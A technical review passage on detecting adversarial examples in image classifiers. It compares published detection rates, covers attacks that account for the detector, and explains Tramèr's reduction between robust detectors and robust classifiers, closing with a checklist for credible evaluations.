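Kernel density, which should be lower for attacked pictures, did worse. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each picture with the closest adversarial example they could find, and the adversarial example had the higher density in 80% of cases. A threshold that rejects low-density pictures would then tend to reject the originals before their attacked versions.

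This seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who found that BIM usually lowered the density on CIFAR-10. But the attacks and networks differed, and density depends on the predicted label. If an attack changes the label from truck to car, the detector compares the original with trucks and the attacked copy with cars. The density rises if the original is an unusual truck and the copy lands near a dense group of cars.

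Lee and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness. In their two CIFAR-10 tests, the combined density and confidence score had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.59 on Carlini–Wagner pictures. The Mahalanobis detector reached 0.87 and 0.96 on the same pictures, so the activations contained a usable signal that the combined score missed.

### When "hard to detect" holds

Published detection rates are reported at very different false positive rates. If the scores roughly follow the bell-shaped model, it can be used to convert them to detection rates at a common false positive rate of 5%. The results below are for CIFAR-10, and each detector was trained on the attack in its row.

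| Detector and classifier | Attack | Published detection rate | Published false positive rate | Estimated detection rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperl and colleagues, plain convolutional | DeepFool | 87% | 16% | 68% |
| Sperl and colleagues, ResNet | DeepFool | 89% | 25% | 60% |
| Metzen and colleagues, rebuilt, ResNet | Carlini–Wagner | 81% | 28% | 43% |
| Sperl and colleagues, plain convolutional | Carlini–Wagner | 72% | 24% | 36% |
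| Sperl and colleagues, ResNet | Carlini–Wagner | 78% | 37% | 29% |

By this estimate, a detector that rejects only 5% of clean pictures would miss about a third of DeepFool attacks and more than half of Carlini–Wagner attacks. These detectors had the advantage of being trained on the same attack they were tested on.

Recent work on fixed-budget attacks also shows that small changes are hard to detect for detectors trained only on clean pictures. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trained small "student" networks on clean pictures to reproduce the feature maps of a ResNet-18. An input's anomaly score rises when the students fail to match the ResNet or disagree with one another. Rojas attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method at increasing strength and compared the average score with thresholds set for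 false positive rates of 10% and 1%.

On MNIST and SVHN, the average score passed both thresholds at very small values of ε, well before the classifier lost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the score didn't pass them until ε reached 8/255 to 16/255, when the classifier was already making more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 size of 1.74, nearly seven times DeepFool's median. DeepFool's changes are better targeted, so their size alone doesn't determine the score, but a detector with this sensitivity would probably miss many DeepFool pictures. Rojas presents the method as a defence against large changes and points to adversarial training and formal verification for small ones.

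DeepFool is hard to detect when the images are varied photographs, the system can reject only a few clean inputs, and the detector was trained on clean images or cruder attacks. It is much easier to detect on MNIST. It is also fairly easy to detect on CIFAR-10 if either the defender trains on DeepFool and can accept false positive rates of 16% to 25%, or the detector measures how close the top two classes are and the attacker doesn't try to hide a near tie.

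## Testing against informed attackers and checking published claims

The DeepFool results described so far all come from attackers who ignored the detector. The researchers attacked the classifier, then ran the detector on the altered pictures. A clean picture usually has a vast number of small changes that would produce a wrong label, and DeepFool returns only the first one it reaches. A detector that rejects that change can still accept many others of the same size, and an attacker who knows about the detector can search for them.

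### Fixed detectors against informed attackers

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues extended one of their attacks to fool the detector as well as the classifier, with an adjustable weight between the two goals. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255. At two of the eleven weights tested, the detector's accuracy fell close to the chance level of 50%, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

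They then trained a second detector against such attackers. They attacked about half of each training batch during training, using the current version of the detector, rather than preparing the attacked pictures in advance. The training settled without much tuning, although the detector and attacker could have kept undoing each other's adjustments. This detector was right more than 70% of the time at every setting.

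That is a modest success, since on an equal mix of clean and adversarial pictures it still allows a false positive rate of up to 60%. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the detector's remaining blind spots may be irregular and hard for a gradient-based search to find. If so, a better search could still find them.

In later, harsher tests, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detectors they examined. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reports that re-evaluations completely broke many published detectors, including some whose designers had tried to test against informed attackers but used attacks that were too weak.

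### A verifier trained against informed attackers

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) centers on this kind of training. Its system keeps the original classifier fixed and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. If the classifier labels a picture "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 30%, the picture's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The system rejects the picture if the score exceeds the threshold for trucks.

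The verifier trains on attacked pictures that fool the classifier, also target the verifier, and produce activations similar to those of the wrong class. To measure that similarity, the researchers select up to 256 activations per class, called the class's activation signature, that best separate genuine members from attacks aimed at that class. The verifier learns to give the attacked pictures their original labels, while another loss term keeps its answers on clean pictures close to the classifier's. The signatures are used only in training. In deployment, the system runs each network once and doesn't read any intermediate activations.

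Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system with ResNet-18 on three datasets, training it three times on each. Every test used 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and assigned to the attacker's chosen wrong class after it. They checked that the change to each image stayed within the size limit, which was 8/255 in L∞ or 3.0 in L2. They also attacked several older detectors, each with an attack designed for it. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted.

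| Dataset | Verifier, L∞ attack | Verifier, L2 attack | Mahalanobis distance, L∞ attack | Trained activation detector, L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | 99.7% | 100% |

The last two columns matter most for activation-based detectors. The Mahalanobis detector here is simplified to ignore how activations vary together, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was below 0.01. Scores of this type did well against attackers unaware of the detector, so their success depended heavily on the attacker not trying to evade them.

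The verifier did much better against L∞ attacks, including two kinds that were not part of its training, but it still accepted more than half of them. It failed almost completely against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The limits on attack size may explain part of the difference. On a 32 × 32 picture, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of at most 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than the verifier's training did. On STL-10's 96 × 96 pictures, 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight.

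Training against informed attackers produced nearly all of the benefit. In one CIFAR-10 run, leaving out this training raised the share of accepted attacks from 54% to 99.8%. Leaving out the activation signatures lowered the share from 57% to 51% on average, so the signatures made detection somewhat worse, though they made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

The system rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean pictures. The classifier was right on 93.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures used, so clean accuracy with rejection is between 87.9% and 93.4%. The researchers did not test DeepFool, and their results at fixed limits don't show the smallest change that would get past both networks.

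### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Few detector papers test against informed attackers this directly. Tramèr found a way to judge the detectors in the other papers by comparing them with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly.

The comparison needs a measure of the whole system, meaning the classifier and its detector. The system is robust on a picture at distance ε if it labels the clean picture correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within ε. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of pictures on which the system is robust. Rejecting a clean picture counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

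Tramèr's theorem says that a system with a certain robust accuracy at distance ε can serve as the basis for a classifier that never rejects anything and has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on the picture. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that picture.
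3. If there is no such picture, output a random label.

For example, suppose the system is robust at distance ε on a clean photograph x of a truck. An attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε/2 away.

1. If the system accepts x′, it labels it "truck", because x′ is well within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects x′, the search covers everything within ε/2 of x′. That includes x itself, which the system accepts, so the search can't come back empty.
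3. The search may find some other accepted picture z first. The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to z, which is ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
4. Because z is within ε of x and the system accepts it, the system must label it "truck". The new classifier therefore outputs "truck".

The same reasoning applies to every picture on which the system is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the system's at ε. Clean accuracy can't fall either, since the classifier repeats every label the system gives.

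Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other, but it can correct only one. If 000 arrives as 010, the nearest valid message is still 000, but if it arrives as 110, the nearest is 111. The code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct, and the same factor of two appears in the theorem.

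### The reverse theorem and its cost

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 also yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts a picture only if the classifier gives the same label to every picture within ε/2 of it.

Suppose an attacker moves the truck photograph x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, x′, as a car. Then the classifier labels everything within ε/2 of x′ "car". But the classifier is also robust on x, which means it labels everything within ε/2 of x "truck". The point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to label it both "car" and "truck". This is impossible, so the attack can't succeed.

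Turning a robust classifier into a detector this way lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean picture only if no change within ε/2 alters its label, so its clean accuracy with rejection equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A classifier in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) labels 95.1% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 72.0% under attacks of up to 8/255. A detector built from it would resist attacks of up to 16/255 on about 72% of pictures, but its clean accuracy would fall to about 72%. If the detector only had to resist attacks of up to 4/255, its clean accuracy would be about 91.7%, the classifier's robust accuracy at 2/255. Both robust accuracies were measured with attacks rather than proved, so the true values may be lower.

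### A limit on accuracy that carries over

The first theorem turns detectors into classifiers, so a proven limit on classifiers also limits detectors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves such a limit for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1.

Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class with probability p = 0.95, and many weak ones. The weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance, but the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time.

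An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the weak features from an average of η to −η, so that they point to the wrong class. The strong feature is far too large for such a change to matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be robust on at most 19% of inputs, and one with 96% clean accuracy can be robust on at most 76%. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and is robust on 95% of inputs.

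Suppose a detector system had 99% clean accuracy with rejection and more than 19% robust accuracy at a distance of 4η. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy at 2η, which is impossible. The same limit therefore applies to detectors at 4η, twice the distance for classifiers. Tramèr's paper prints half the distance at this point, but the theorem gives twice.

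In this task, a detector does no better even at 2η. The strong feature points to the wrong class in 5% of genuine inputs, and a system with 99% clean accuracy must accept most of these and classify them by their weak features. The attack produces inputs that are statistically identical to these, so the system also accepts the attack's inputs and labels them incorrectly.

Robust image classifiers do tend to lose clean accuracy, although the theorem doesn't show that photographs have the same structure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with undefended networks, using the same or a similar architecture where possible. Classifiers defended against L∞ attacks lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, and those defended against L2 attacks of up to 0.5 lost 3.5 on CIFAR-10. However, the most robust classifier in the L2 group had a clean accuracy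 of 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for an undefended network of a related but not identical design.

### Turning the theorem into a check

Most detector papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can calculate a lower limit for it. The system fails on a picture in one of three ways: the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version, or the detector misses an attack. The share of attacks that it misses is the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate. Some pictures may fail in more than one way, so adding the three rates can only overstate the total:

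robust error ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error

Tramèr applies this to a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean error was 5%. Against attacks that took the detector into account, with L2 perturbations of up to 4, the detector had a false negative rate of at most 19% at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The robust error is therefore at most 5% + 19% + 20% = 44%, and the robust accuracy is at least 56%.

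By the theorem, this detector would yield a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. Either the detector contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or the attack used to test it was too weak. The results on MNIST point to a weak attack. The distance limit there was 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace one digit with another, which no detector should be able to catch reliably.

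Tramèr ran the check on 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a more robust classifier than any then known. The table includes several detectors that appeared earlier, as well as those by Ma and Liu (whose method is unrelated to the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) score), Roth and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
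|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

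Only the last two pass. Passing doesn't show that a detector works, since a modest claim can be wrong too.

### The same claims against classifiers of 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of these claims might be less surprising now. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison classifies 75.3% of pictures correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, and the best ImageNet classifier reaches 62.1% at 4/255. Both date from 2024, the latest year in the public ranking that Bunzel used.

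Several old claims imply higher robust accuracy than the best current classifiers achieve. Lee and colleagues' result implies 81% at a distance of 10/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows, so no classifier in Bunzel's comparison can exceed 75.3% at that distance. Ma and Liu's result implies 96% at 2/255, compared with 91.7% for Huang and colleagues' classifier. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 detector implies 76% at 5/255, well above the best current figure for the smaller distance of 4/255.

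Ma and Liu's ImageNet result is no longer unusual. It implies 68% robust accuracy at a distance of 1/255, and one of Huang and colleagues' classifiers already reaches 67.5% at twice that distance. A claim that fails the check may therefore be correct but beyond what classifiers could do when it was published, which is a reason to compare it with the latest ones. Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which it levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some attacked pictures also fool people.

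The verifier from *Learning to Verify* passes this check easily. On CIFAR-10, its false positive rate of 5.6%, false negative rate of 57.2% and clean error of 6.6% add up to 69.4%, so its robust accuracy against the L∞ attack tested at 8/255 is at least 30.6%. Its robust accuracy can't be much above 40%, because more than half of the attacks on correctly labelled images got through.

This result is believable but not strong. An adversarially trained network that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline reaches 55.3% at the same distance without any detector, with a clean accuracy of 84.6%. The verifier system has higher clean accuracy, at least 87.9%, but is less robust. The baseline network is larger than the verifier's ResNet-18, which accounts for some of the gap. Networks that also train on millions of generated pictures do better on both clean accuracy and robustness.

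### What the check leaves open

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is far too slow to use. Whenever the system rejects a picture, the classifier has to search a space with thousands of dimensions for an accepted one, and for a neural network no efficient method is guaranteed to find it. A detector that fails the check therefore implies that a very good but slow classifier exists. This doesn't contradict any proven fact, because such a classifier might exist even though nobody has built a fast one.

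Tramèr doubts this because robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Tramèr's construction adds no data and does its extra computation only when it classifies an image.

Newer results complicate the argument somewhat. Huang and colleagues report 55.3% robust accuracy for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, and about 71% for networks that also train on 50 million images from a generative model, which was itself trained only on CIFAR-10. Much of this improvement therefore came from extra computation, although during training.

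The check is also limited in practice because many papers tested only stored attacks, and Tramèr treats their error rates as estimates for the worst attack within the given distance. The theorem doesn't apply to the weaker claim that a detector catches attackers who don't know about it. The check also needs both error rates at the same threshold, so it doesn't work for papers that report only an AUROC. It doesn't cover stickers and other patches either, because the usual measure of their size doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on.

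Rejection may also help more when combined with other methods. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Two Heads are Better than One* that Tramèr's result concerns rejection alone. They combine rejection with transduction, in which the defender adapts the model to the unlabelled test inputs before answering, and show that the combination can reduce the training data needed for robustness.

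### Detectors that come with a proof

Some detectors are mathematically guaranteed to reject every successful attack up to a certain size. Their robust accuracy doesn't depend on how good the test attack was, so they are a fair test of the theory.

Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. As expected from the theorems, the detector was robust at twice the distance with almost the same accuracy.

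Certified detectors are a practical version of the reverse theorem. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes a calculation that can prove that no change within a given distance alters a picture's label. The detector rejects any picture for which the proof fails. This catches every attack within that distance, but the detector also rejects some clean pictures whose labels are stable, because the calculation is conservative.

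An October 2026 detector by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one above, shows how quickly the loss of clean accuracy grows. It uses the margin, the gap between the highest output and the next. A successful attack of size at most ε must cross a decision boundary, where the margin is zero. If the classifier's Lipschitz constant is L, the margin can grow to at most √2 · L · ε by the end of the attack. The detector therefore rejects every picture with a margin below this value, which is about 0.14 when L = 1 and ε = 0.1.

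The researchers tested the rule on SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and compared it with a detector that uses SortNet's robustness guarantee. On CIFAR-10, both the rule and the detector reject every successful attack within the limit.

| L2 limit | Clean pictures rejected, margin rule | Clean pictures rejected, SortNet's own guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22% |
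| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 100% |

No useful value of L is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one around each image. On an undefended VGG16, the resulting detectors caught all the attacks tested, though the proof covered only about 62% to 83% of them. Of the attacks designed to evade the detectors, none succeeded on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet.

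On VGG16, detection rejected about 30% of clean pictures at a limit of 0.1 and 75% at 0.3. DeepFool's median change on another undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.26, so reliable protection against changes of that size could mean losing most of the clean accuracy. Making the classifier more robust first reduces this loss considerably. After adversarial training, one of the detectors rejected 32% of clean pictures at a limit of 0.5, down from 94%.

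### Reporting DeepFool as a curve

Tramèr's check needs a distance ε, but DeepFool sets no limit on the size of its changes, so a result like "the detector caught 87% of DeepFool pictures" combines tiny changes with larger ones. Plotting a curve against the size of the change solves this, and robust accuracy with detection is the natural quantity to plot.

For each clean picture, the tester records the size of the smallest change found that makes the whole system accept a wrong label. If the system rejects or mislabels the clean picture, the tester records zero. The curve's height at ε is the share of pictures whose recorded size is greater than ε. At ε = 0, this share equals the clean accuracy with rejection.

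Suppose a tester uses ten pictures. The system rejects one of them before the tester changes it. For eight others, the smallest successful changes have L2 sizes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2. The tester finds no successful change for the last picture.

| Distance ε | Pictures still safe | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
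| 1.0 | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Testing with stored DeepFool pictures gives a curve that is too optimistic. When the detector rejects one of them, the tester has found no successful attack on that picture and counts it as safe at every distance, although another change of the same size might get through. The curve then flattens out instead of falling to zero. A report can still include this curve if it is labeled as the result for an attacker who didn't know about the detector. The report should also include the curve for an informed attacker, and the curve for the classifier alone to show how much the detector adds.

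The theorem then applies at every point. A system with 70% robust accuracy at distance 0.25 implies that a classifier exists with 70% robust accuracy at distance 0.125. Readers can compare that figure with the robust accuracy of the best published classifier at 0.125.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- **Clean cost:** the classifier's accuracy without the detector, the false positive rate and the clean accuracy with rejection, all at a threshold fixed before the test.
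- **The attacker's knowledge:** separate results for an attacker who ignores the detector and for one who knows it fully and attacks its actual score.
- **Attack success:** how often the attack fools the classifier alone, and how often it gets past the classifier and detector together. A weak attack can make any detector look good.
- **Size of the change:** the distance measure, the pixel scale and a check that every picture stays within the limit. For DeepFool and other minimal-perturbation attacks, the curve described above.
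- **Variety:** several attacks, some of them absent from the detector's training, under both L2 and L∞, with the implementation and settings of each.
- **Repeatability:** results from several training runs, including the failed ones.
- **Plausibility:** the robust accuracy with detection, next to that of the best current classifier at half the distance.
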